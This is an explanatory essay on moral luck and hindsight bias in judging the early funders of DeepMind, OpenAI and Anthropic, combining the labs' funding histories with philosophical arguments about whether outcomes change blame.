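# Moral luck and hindsight bias in judging the early funders of AI labs

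## Who funded these labs early, and what are they blamed for?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude models, are three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Each began small: DeepMind as a London start-up in 2010, OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, and Anthropic as a breakaway from OpenAI in 2021. None of them had much to sell at first, and much of their money came from a few rich people and the funds and foundations they controlled. These early funders are the donors and investors who backed a lab before many people expected it to succeed. The term excludes corporate partners such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose billions mostly came later.

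Several early funders gave money because they feared AI and hoped that careful people would build it more safely. The labs now compete to build more powerful systems, and some of the same funders call that competition dangerous. Their case raises the old problem of whether to judge people by what they could foresee or by what happened. Philosophers discuss it as moral luck, the apparent fact that people deserve more or less blame or praise because of things they did not control. Psychologists have studied a related error, hindsight bias, in which people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was.

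### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind to "solve intelligence", with no product in mind, and struggled to find investors. One angel investor, David Gammon, made them pitch to his wife and teenage sons before he would commit. In December 2010 Founders Fund, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, paid $2.3 million for nearly half of the company. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future* takes that figure from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Luke Nosek represented the firm on DeepMind's board, where the founders always kept a majority.

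Thiel does not seem to have backed DeepMind for safety reasons. According to an online *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, he liked the company in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream. Founders Fund then went back on a promise to put $10 million into the third funding round, and DeepMind came close to missing payroll.

In a 2012 conversation, Elon Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from threats on Earth. Hassabis answered that it would not help if AI followed people there. Musk invested in DeepMind soon afterwards to learn more about the technology, Business Insider reported.

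Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, invested later and put in less money than many accounts suggest. He says his investment fund took part only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. But he sat on the board, so his influence may have been larger than his stake. In a 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said his aim was "to displace money that doesn't care".

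Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Mallaby puts the price at $650 million, while earlier press reports put it at $500 million or $600 million. According to the British company register, Founders Fund then held 4,490,487 of 16,406,358 shares, or 27%, and Musk's trust held 505,051, about 3%. Those counts appear in Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Thiel's fund did hold more than any one of the three founders, but together they held about five million shares, more than the fund.

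### OpenAI

OpenAI's first funders donated their money and received no shares. On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The donors it named were Musk, Thiel, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Y Combinator's research arm, and the companies Amazon Web Services and Infosys. OpenAI said they had committed $1 billion in total, and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

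Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them by email to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) published that email after Musk sued it, and reported receiving less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. Together, that is roughly a seventh of the announced $1 billion, and some of it came from donors who were not on the 2015 list.

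OpenAI was fighting Musk's lawsuit when it released those figures, but the court record is consistent with them. In a January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, which FindLaw reproduces, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's gifts at about $38 million. He gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Neither side disputed these amounts. The order also describes the purpose of the gifts. The founders had agreed that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people on virtually every intellectual task), and that safety should be a "first-class requirement".

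Musk was co-chair of OpenAI with Altman until February 2018, when he left the board after a quarrel over who would control a planned for-profit arm. He had already suspended his quarterly gifts in 2017, and Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries. Altman recalled during the 2026 trial that OpenAI was then running "on a shoestring". TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* lists the other major donors of the period, including Hoffman's foundation, the video game executive Gabe Newell, Good Ventures (the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna) and Alameda Research, the trading firm of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

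The most disputed grant from this period came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organisation that works closely with Good Ventures, recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. The total was not far short of what Musk gave. Under the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and began overseeing its safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money itself.

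### Anthropic

Dario Amodei had led much of OpenAI's work on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Their new company, Anthropic, went back to raising money by selling shares. On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million to pay for research into AI systems that people can steer, interpret and rely on. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive.

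Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Rather than take a board seat himself, he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation," because one more competitor might speed everyone up.

Moskovitz became a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. He told *The New York Times* in November 2026 that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

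Anthropic's second round, in 2022, was far bigger, raising $580 million. Bankman-Fried led it, and Tallinn was among the returning investors. About $500 million came from FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, in return for non-voting shares. So the largest investment by any early funder in any of the three labs gave the funder no formal say in how the lab behaved. FTX went bankrupt that November. It held about 8% of Anthropic, according to BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million*, and its estate arranged to sell two-thirds of that stake for $884 million.

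### What the labs became

DeepMind, which merged with Google's other main AI group, makes the Gemini models. Mallaby told Axios for *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that Gemini pushed OpenAI into a "code red" effort to keep up at the end of 2025. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it, and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July and well over $10 billion more later. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. Musk's side called it an $800 billion venture in court, and its non-profit parent owns about a quarter, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump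 in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at $81.3 billion. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The early funders fared very differently. Musk has no stake in OpenAI. In 2019 he asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm, and he later sued over what had become of his gifts. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of the gifts. Tallinn's Anthropic shares made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), although Semafor was already calling him one in 2023. Moskovitz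 and Tuna moved their shares, now worth billions, into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Early investors took little cash out in Anthropic's IPO itself, since existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

### The charge and the defence

Each new lab was partly a reaction to the one before. OpenAI's founders did not want Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to reach general AI first. Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI to build it safely. Musk left OpenAI saying that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build it himself. In July 2023 he announced his own lab, xAI. *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Pastis, 2023) contrasts that move with his earlier warnings.

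Race dynamics is the usual name for competition in which each lab moves faster, or takes less care, because its rivals may get ahead. It can happen even if no one is reckless. Suppose a lab would like to test a model for three more months, but a rival is about to release something similar. The lab may lose customers, staff and investors if it waits, so it tests for one month. The rival's managers can anticipate this and shorten their own tests. Everyone involved might prefer that all the labs slow down, but no lab wants to slow down alone. Labs can resist this pressure up to a point. According to Tallinn, Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier than it did, but held it back over safety concerns.

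Early funders are blamed for helping to start this race or speeding it up, partly through their money. In 2010, Mallaby writes, DeepMind could find no other capital, and Founders Fund's $2.3 million helped keep researchers working on an idea that one prominent scientist had called nonsense. Funders are also blamed for the endorsement that came with their money. When someone known for worrying about AI funds a lab, recruits and other donors may take that as a sign that the lab is the responsible one. The online essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* mainly blames the people who did the work. It argues that managers at OpenAI, including Amodei, "joined forces to accelerate development" by scaling up the GPT models before Anthropic existed, whatever some of them promised about safety. If that is right, the people who financed Amodei's next company were backing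 someone with a record of speeding up AI development.

Thiel, Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried each gave, or at least pledged, money to two of the three labs. Whatever they intended, they were backing competing labs, which adds to the charge against them and is easy to miss when each lab is considered separately.

The usual defence is that the funders meant to make AI safer and could not have known how things would turn out. These claims about motive and knowledge fit some funders better than others. Thiel's reasons for backing DeepMind had little to do with safety, so the claim about motive does not help him. Tallinn's motive is well attested, but he also says he saw the risk of proliferation when he invested, which makes it harder for him to plead ignorance. Some funders add that the labs would have found the money elsewhere, a causal claim that needs separate evidence.

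The dispute rests on two ways of judging a decision. An ex ante judgement considers the information and reasons available when someone made the decision, while an ex post judgement considers what happened afterwards. Suppose a woman lends her neighbour a ladder. She has checked that it is sound, and he has cleaned gutters for years, but he slips and breaks his leg. Lending the ladder was reasonable ex ante, even though it turned out badly ex post. Now suppose that one rung had an obvious crack, that she never checked for it, and that he came down unhurt. The decision was careless ex ante, even though it turned out well ex post. Her not knowing about the crack does not excuse her, because the information *available* to a person includes what she could easily have found out.

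Evidence about the results of early funding is plentiful, but evidence about what the funders thought at the time is patchier. OpenAI's launch announcement and Open Philanthropy's account of its grant both date from the time of the gifts. Tallinn's remark about displacing careless money dates from 2023, when Anthropic was two years old. Moskovitz's "safety, not racing" comment appeared on the day Anthropic went public, and Thiel's reasons for backing DeepMind come from a biography published more than fifteen years after he invested. The three later accounts may well be accurate, but they were given when everyone involved knew how large the labs had grown.

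## Can luck change how much blame a person deserves?

Whether to judge the early funders ex ante or ex post depends partly on whether a result they did not control can make them more blameworthy. Philosophers usually approach this question by comparing people who differ only in their luck. For example, two drivers have both forgotten to get their brakes checked. One gets home safely, but the other has to brake for a child, the brakes fail, and the child dies. The drivers were equally careless, and neither could control where a child would run. Yet most people would blame the driver who killed the child far more, and he would also blame himself more.

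Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this puzzle famous in two papers, both called "Moral Luck", that first appeared in 1976. Williams coined the term and expected it to sound like a contradiction, because many people think morality is the one area where luck does not count. That view rests on the control principle, which Dana Nelkin gives in its standard wording in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004): we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. So two people who differ only in things neither of them controlled deserve the same assessment.

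People already apply this principle in easy cases. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her once you learn that someone pushed her. If both drivers had looked after their brakes and driven carefully, few people would think worse of the one who hit the child. He would feel terrible, a feeling Williams called agent-regret, but Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, thought that he would have nothing to reproach himself for. But if the driver was even slightly negligent, he will blame himself for the death, when he would have blamed himself only a little for the brakes if no child had appeared. Nagel treated that extra blame as a case of moral luck.

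### A lab that did not take off

The early funders have a rough counterpart in the people who backed Vicarious, though real cases rarely match as neatly as the two drivers do. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded this AI lab in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2010, the year DeepMind started, and they too wanted to build machines that think and learn like people. Founders Fund and Moskovitz helped finance its launch in February 2011, two months after Founders Fund invested in DeepMind. Good Ventures led a $15 million round in 2012. Vicarious (2020) named Thiel and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg on its website among the investors in a $40 million round, which dates from 2014.

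Musk also invested in Vicarious, and he gave a single reason for backing both labs. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he was not trying to make a return and liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on" (Weiss 2014, *Elon Musk*). According to the transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, he added that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome".

It was also not obvious by 2017 that Vicarious had fallen behind. When Open Philanthropy explained its grant to OpenAI, it said it wanted to be close to an organisation that openly aimed at transformative AI, advanced the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It said Vicarious might fit too, but that it could not be confident because Vicarious published so much less about its work.

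Vicarious never led the field. In 2013 it announced software that could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and later moved into robotics. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 293*, that by 2022 Vicarious had spent "the better part of a decade trying to build superintelligence" (Clark, 2022). That year Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought it. Vicarious had raised $250 million, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*. That is nearly twice what OpenAI reported receiving in donations, but hardly anyone blames Vicarious's backers for the AI race.

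The comparison is flawed, partly because Vicarious modelled its software on theories of how the brain works. A well-advised investor might have thought this less likely to succeed than DeepMind's approach, in which case the difference in results was not all luck. Vicarious was also more secretive, so two equally careful investors would not have had equal information. Nor was it entirely separate from the race. George and a small team joined DeepMind after the sale, and *Google Brings Robotics Startup Intrinsic In-House to Boost AI* (Ticong, Ekpotu and Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Alphabet moved Intrinsic into Google in 2026 to link its robotics with DeepMind and Gemini. OpenAI's donors make a poorer match than DeepMind's investors, since they gave their money away and Open Philanthropy got a board seat with its grant. Musk's stakes in DeepMind and Vicarious are the closest real pair, because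 the investor and his stated reason were the same.

To isolate luck, take an idealised case in which two investors had the same information, motives and level of care, but one backed DeepMind and the other backed Vicarious. Suppose also that DeepMind's growth does serious harm and Vicarious did none. Does the DeepMind investor deserve more blame?

### How far luck reaches

Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck. Resultant luck is luck in how one's actions turn out, and it is the only difference between the two investors. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices one faces. Someone who led a quiet life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed in Germany. Likewise, most people had no chance to make a bad investment in DeepMind in 2010, because they lacked the money and had never heard of the company. Constitutive luck is luck in one's character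 and abilities, such as an inborn taste for contrarian bets. Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine what one does, and it raises the problem of free will.

The control principle seems to rule out all four kinds of moral luck. If we set aside the result, we can still judge the DeepMind investor's decision. But she could make that decision only because she was rich and someone offered her shares, so perhaps we should judge her by what she would have done in other situations. That depends on her character, which she did not choose, and on earlier causes she did not control. Nagel concluded that the area in which we can legitimately judge anyone shrinks "to an extensionless point". He thought the problem might have no solution, because we cannot give up either the principle or the everyday judgements that conflict with it.

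For ordinary negligence, Nagel suggested that people seem to set blame by multiplying the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. This can only be a rough guide, because a drunk driver who got home without hitting anyone would get zero blame. But it explains why a faultless driver deserves no blame even for a death. If funding worked the same way, a faultless investor would deserve no blame no matter how much harm her lab caused.

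Nagel thought that high-stakes gambles work differently, because their outcome can turn praise into blame. The Decembrists, who led Russian troops in revolt in 1825, would be heroes if they had overthrown the tsar. They failed, and so they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. Nagel denied that a careful enough decision would have protected them from reproach whatever happened. He also pointed out that people can work out such verdicts before they know the outcome. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she runs back upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. A donor in 2015 could have reasoned in the same way that she would have done well if OpenAI made AI safer and badly if it set off a race.

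This shows that judging by results need not be a reaction to learning them, but it doesn't show that judging this way is fair. A roulette player can decide in advance that a win will prove his skill, but he will still be wrong if he wins, because the result depends on luck.

Williams was more interested in whether success can justify a decision. His main example was a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art without knowing whether he will be any good. Williams thought that only success could justify him. Nagel replied that this might explain how the painter feels about his life, but it does not show that those feelings are moral ones. Williams later accepted that morality in the strict sense excludes luck, but concluded that morality in that sense matters less than people suppose, because much of what they care about in a life depends on luck. If he was right,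 an investor whose lab made the world safer could look back on her decision as justified without deserving any more moral praise.

### The case against resultant luck

Many philosophers think that the two careless drivers, and so the two investors, deserve equal blame. They then have to explain why the drivers seem so different. Norvin Richards argued that results are only evidence of what people are like. Nobody can see directly how determined a would-be murderer was, so people judge by what happened. A killing is good evidence that he meant it, while a failed attempt leaves more doubt. On this account, a result changes what observers are entitled to conclude about someone without changing what he deserves.

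Richards's argument works best when little else is known about a person's motives, so it helps less in Musk's case. Musk gave the same reason for investing in DeepMind and Vicarious, so it is hard to see how DeepMind's success could reveal more about his motives than Vicarious's failure does. If backing DeepMind still seems worse, either that impression is mistaken or results affect blame for some reason other than what they reveal about motives.

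Michael Zimmerman's explanation, which does not rely on ignorance, distinguishes how much a person is responsible *for* from how blameworthy she is. A murderer is responsible for more things than someone who tries to kill and fails, because he is responsible for a death. But they are equally blameworthy, because they made the same choice for the same reasons. Likewise, the DeepMind investor may be responsible for more than the Vicarious investor without being a worse person or deserving harsher blame.

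Being responsible for more bad things often makes someone more blameworthy. A man who robs ten banks deserves more blame than a man who robs one, but he also makes more bad choices, and Zimmerman's claim concerns people who make the same choices. Darren Domsky, another philosopher, objects that ordinary people think the unlucky driver is more blameworthy, not just that he has more to answer for. That judgment still needs explaining, and part of the explanation may be that people usually hear about only one driver. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that people who compare both cases tend to blame the two drivers equally.

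Enoch and Marmor give a fuller version of the case in *The Case Against Moral Luck*. Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, while Brian kills a pedestrian. Nagel held that how things turn out determines what a person has done, and Brian has killed someone while Arnold has not. Enoch and Marmor answer that people are responsible for their actions only under certain descriptions. Suppose that Brian's victim was about to discover a cure for AIDS. Then Brian has also prevented a cure that would have saved millions, but nobody would hold him morally responsible for those deaths. So Brian can cause something without being to blame for it.

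In their view, blame depends on how foreseeable or likely the consequence was, given the information available when the person acted. Arnold and Brian could equally have foreseen that driving drunk might kill a pedestrian. A third driver, Cynthia, takes every care but still kills a man who steps out unexpectedly. She is not morally responsible for his death, although she caused it.

If this is right, the two investors deserve equal blame. Perhaps anyone who financed an ambitious AI lab around 2011 should have seen a serious danger. In that case both investors deserve blame, though the Vicarious investor has so far escaped it. Or perhaps the danger was too remote, and neither deserves blame. The control principle requires equal treatment but does not determine how harsh it should be, so lenient treatment of Vicarious's backers does not by itself excuse DeepMind's.

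Enoch and Marmor separate being blameworthy from the reactions that go with blame, such as punishment, condemnation and remorse, so they do not conclude that Arnold and Brian should be treated alike in every way. Society may have good reasons to punish Brian more, such as deterring others, that are unrelated to how blameworthy he is. Similarly, someone who loses money on a sound investment does not deserve condemnation, but nobody owes her a refund.

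Some philosophers reject this separation because they think being blameworthy means being a fitting target of such reactions. On their view, if Brian is a fitting target for more anger, he is more blameworthy. Enoch and Marmor reply that anger at a person is fitting because he is blameworthy, not the other way round. They add that even their opponents must accept that some reactions depend on things other than blameworthiness, since otherwise nobody could criticise a punishment as too harsh for the guilt involved.

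Matt Talbert offers an argument that suits funding cases well. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Theories of causation disagree about how much each assassin contributed. But we can know how blameworthy the assassins are without settling that dispute, and a person who changed her mind about causation would not think better or worse of them. Talbert reasons that if the size of someone's causal contribution does not affect her blameworthiness, the outcome itself should not affect it either. Many investors put money into DeepMind, and some of it might have come from elsewhere if they had declined. Talbert's argument implies that we could assess an investor's blameworthiness without working out her share in the result, although we would still need that share to know what she is responsible for.

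### The case for resultant luck

Michael Moore starts from the reactions that Richards and the others try to explain away. People resent those who harm them more than those who only might have. They feel guiltier when they cause harm themselves, and when they face a hard choice, they feel that its consequences affect its moral quality. Moore thinks the simplest explanation is the best, which is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Kneer and Machery's finding counts against this. If people really thought that a death made Brian more blameworthy, they should still think so when they compare him with Arnold.

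Moore also argues that the control principle seems plausible because people who say luck should not affect blame are usually thinking of freak events, such as a sudden hurricane-force wind that blows a bullet off course. A gunman who hits his target on a calm day is not lucky in that sense, even though he did not control the weather. This argument applies only partly to the funders. DeepMind's founders set out to build general intelligence, so their investors can hardly call the company's progress a fluke. But few people in 2010 expected such a small company to get far, and a race between labs also required many later decisions by other people.

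Michael Otsuka takes a more limited position. He thinks people are blameworthy only if they could have acted in a way that left them entirely free of blame, so Cynthia, the careful driver, is not blameworthy. But someone who chooses to drive recklessly has accepted a gamble she should have declined, and if she kills a dog, she is more blameworthy than if she had missed it. Otsuka points out that the dead dog's owner would reasonably resent her more than the owner of a dog that escaped would. Zimmerman's distinction provides a reply, which is that the dead dog's owner has more to resent her *for*. That may explain the greater resentment even if the driver is equally blameworthy in both cases.

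All these arguments rely on reactions that the other side regards as mistaken. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, tries to avoid this by starting from circumstantial luck, which most philosophers who reject resultant luck still accept. They think, for example, that a judge who takes a bribe is more blameworthy than one who would have taken it but never got the offer. Hartman then describes three assassins with the same plan. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and cannot fire. Off-Target fires, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Bullseye fires and kills her victim.

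Sneezy and Off-Target differ only in circumstantial luck, and anyone who accepts that kind of luck should agree that Off-Target is more blameworthy. The difference between Off-Target and Bullseye looks much the same. In both pairs, the intentions are nearly identical, luck makes the difference, and what happens depends on a voluntary choice. By analogy, Bullseye is more blameworthy than Off-Target, so resultant luck is real. The same comparison can be made with three investors. One agrees to buy shares in a lab but falls ill, and the round closes without her. Another invests in a lab that stalls, and a third invests in a lab that comes to lead a dangerous race.

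Nelkin questions the first comparison. Sneezy decided to kill and followed her plan until the last second, and it is far from obvious that a sneeze makes her less blameworthy than Off-Target. Circumstantial luck is more convincing when people's lives have differed more, as with the Nazi collaborator and the man who moved to Argentina. But the man in Argentina never planned or decided to do anything of the kind, so that pair gives Hartman a weaker analogy to Off-Target and Bullseye, who did exactly the same thing.

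Hartman's opponents can also say that Off-Target and Bullseye freely performed the same action, whereas Sneezy never acted. Hartman replies that this matters only if blame depends solely on free actions, which is the point in dispute, so they need an independent reason to believe it. Enoch supplies one in a later paper, with the example of a basketball coach who has to choose a player for the last shot of a tied game. Whether her choice was rational depends on the odds as she could judge them, not on whether the ball goes in. If we can judge the rationality of a choice without looking at its result, we can plausibly judge its moral quality that way too. Blame may involve more than the moral quality of a choice, but Hartman's side would then have to say what else it involves and why luck should affect it.

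Hartman's argument is a more cautious version of Moore's objection that "luck is luck", meaning that if luck is irrelevant anywhere, it is irrelevant everywhere. On this view, anyone who ignores luck in results must also ignore luck in circumstances and character, and by Nagel's reasoning little is then left to blame anyone for. Hartman finds Moore's slogan unhelpful because it simply asserts that all luck is alike. But anyone who says results are irrelevant because people don't control them must still explain why the same reasoning doesn't make circumstances and character irrelevant too.

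Zimmerman accepts most of this consequence. He thinks a person who would have done wrong in other circumstances is as blameworthy as one who did, even if there is nothing she is to blame *for*. On this view, a millionaire who never heard of DeepMind but would have invested in it carelessly is as blameworthy as someone who did.

Hartman gives a good reason not to blame people for what they would have done. He imagines Charles, who has never gambled recklessly but would gamble away the family savings if he lost his job. An angel tells his wife, Jan, and she blames him for this now. Charles keeps his job, thinks such gambling is wrong and has no plan to do it, so he couldn't make sense of her anger. Enoch and Marmor suggest that we hesitate to blame people in such cases mainly because we can never be sure what they would have done. But Jan is sure, and her blame still seems misplaced, so uncertainty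 can't be the whole explanation.

Philosophers who want to accept luck in circumstances but not in results therefore need a reason to draw the line there. Beach (2012) argues in *Moral Luck* that luck may decide which options a person has, but that she still controls which one she takes, and this is enough for responsibility. Eduardo Rivera-López proposes accepting luck only where we could not hold anyone responsible without it. We can judge an investor's choice without knowing how it turned out, but we have nothing to judge if she never had a choice. Hartman thinks this argument assumes what it needs to prove. Enoch and Marmor admit that the line is rough, but think morality would collapse without some distinction between what people do and what merely happens afterwards.

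These replies are enough to answer Moore's slogan. The objection shows that lack of control cannot be the whole reason for ignoring results, because nobody fully controls their options either. But a person's options are part of the decision, and judging it well requires knowing them. The result comes later and cannot change how well the person chose.

This may still seem unfair to rich investors, who had a chance to go badly wrong that most people never get. Philip Swenson argues that such chances also bring opportunities for praise. Suppose a woman sees a drowning child and has a 90% chance of rescuing the child. She would earn 10 units of praise if she did and 90 units of blame if she did not. Her expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as for someone who never encounters a drowning child. The numbers are invented, and praise and blame may not balance in real life, but the example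 shows that having more opportunities to do wrong is not necessarily unfair in itself.

### Results, acts and people

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow once we know what people are judging. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* lists several things that luck might affect, including what someone is responsible for, whether her action was justified and how good or bad she is as a person. Judgements of a result are the simplest. Enoch and Marmor observe that one earthquake is worse than another if it kills more people, even if nobody is at fault. Similarly, if DeepMind's growth does great harm, that result is bad however sensible its investors were.

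Judgements of the person are at the other extreme, and even Hartman thinks that luck in results does not affect them. He separates a person's moral record, which includes what she has brought about, from her moral worth, which depends on what she freely does and would do in other situations. Brian has a worse record than Arnold but is not a worse man. Hartman thinks that people who insist on equal blame have confused record with worth. He and Zimmerman both think that the unlucky person is responsible for more and is no worse as a person, but they disagree about whether her worse record means that she deserves more blame.

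We can judge an act as well as its result and the person who did it. On the actual-consequence view, the right act is the one that actually leads to the best result. On the expected-consequence view, it is the one with the best prospects given the evidence, with each possible result weighted by its probability. In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson devised the best-known case used to choose between these views. A doctor is treating a patient for a skin complaint that is unpleasant but not dangerous. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

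She should prescribe drug A. Suppose that partial relief is worth 8, a full cure 10 and death −1,000. Drug A then has an expected value of 8, while drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495. Yet on the actual-consequence view drug A is certainly the wrong choice, because one of the other two drugs would do better, and the doctor knows this when she prescribes it. The view is therefore of little use to someone who has to decide, since it implies that the only sensible choice is wrong.

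Defenders of the actual-consequence view can answer that they are not offering advice. They can say that the doctor was wrong to choose drug A but deserves no blame for it, and that she would deserve a great deal of blame for gambling on drug B, even if it turned out to be the cure. This position is consistent, but it means that calling an act right or wrong no longer tells us whether to blame anyone. So a critic who calls an investment in DeepMind wrong because of what followed has not yet said whether the investor deserves blame.

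Some gambles have no safe option like drug A. Enoch and Marmor imagine someone who can pull only one of two handles. One will save a hundred people and the other will do nothing, but she doesn't know which is which. If she guesses wrong, she has nothing to reproach herself for. A funder who believed that dangerous AI was coming anyway might see her choice this way. But funders can usually keep their money or spend it on something safer, so Jackson's doctor is often the better comparison.

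On the expected-consequence view, a decision can also be wrong even when it will probably turn out well. Suppose a funder sees a 90% chance that a lab will make AI a little safer, which she values at 1, and a 10% chance that it will speed up a dangerous race, which she values at −20. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. She should turn the lab down, even though there is a 90% chance she would be glad she had funded it.

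Blame also depends on how the funder arrived at her probabilities. If only her own beliefs counted, she could make any investment right by refusing to think about the risks. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, argues that to meet one's obligations, one must care about other people's welfare, but also assess the facts and probabilities and allow for one's own fallibility. He gives the example of a civilised politician whose wishful thinking leads him to appease an aggressor. A funder who doesn't assess the risks is like the woman who never checked her ladder.

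### Careful and careless funders

Two imaginary funders show where these positions differ. The careful funder asks what the lab plans to do, how rivals are likely to respond and what would happen if she didn't fund it, and reasonably concludes that the expected benefits outweigh the risks. The careless funder asks nothing, although a few questions would have shown him that the risks were too high. The table compares their situations.

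| Position | Careful funder, harmful result | Careless funder, harmful result | Careless funder, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results never change how blameworthy someone is (Zimmerman, Enoch and Marmor) | No blame | Blame for taking the risk | The same blame |
| Results can add to existing fault (Otsuka) | No blame | More blame than for the risk alone | Blame for the risk alone |
| Actual-consequence view of the act | Wrong act | Wrong act | Right act, if nothing else would have done better |
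| Expected-consequence view of the act | Right act | Wrong act | Wrong act |

Zimmerman and Otsuka disagree about how much to blame a careless funder, but they agree that a careful one deserves no blame. Nagel thinks that even reasonable people put their moral position at risk when they take high-stakes gambles, but he grants that we can also assess the decision by what they could have known at the time. For most of these positions, then, whether a particular funder was careful matters more than whether resultant luck exists.

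The table leaves out a careless funder who happens to back a lab that a careful one would also have chosen. One person might study DeepMind for six months before investing, while another might agree to invest over lunch. If the evidence available to both supported the investment, both did the right thing on the expected-consequence view. The second investor can still be criticized, because he would have backed a reckless lab too. That is a criticism of him rather than of the investment, and it would hold even if the lab he funded did only good.

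Similar reasoning applies to praise. Enoch and Marmor describe Debbie, who risks her life to save a drowning child, and Edward, who would have done the same but never gets the chance. They think we have good reasons to celebrate Debbie and not Edward, partly because her story can inspire other people. But these reasons for praising her in public do not show that she is the better person. A lab's success may give similar reasons to celebrate its funders without making them more praiseworthy than people who backed a similar lab that failed.

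Good results do even less for funders who were not trying to achieve them. A funder can deserve blame for a harm he never wanted if he should have foreseen it, but it is much less plausible that he deserves moral praise for a benefit he did not care about. Thiel seems to have invested in DeepMind largely because he liked a contrarian bet. If DeepMind turns out to make the world much safer, he could claim to have picked a winner, but it would be odd to praise him for the safety. Tallinn did want to make AI safer. If he also weighed the risks carefully, defenders of the control principle would give him the same credit whether or not his investments help.

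## How much does knowing the outcome sway people's judgement?

On most views of moral luck, a funder's blame depends at least partly on how careful she was. But anyone who judges her care today knows what became of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and must set that knowledge aside. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can do this and found that people are generally bad at it and often don't notice.

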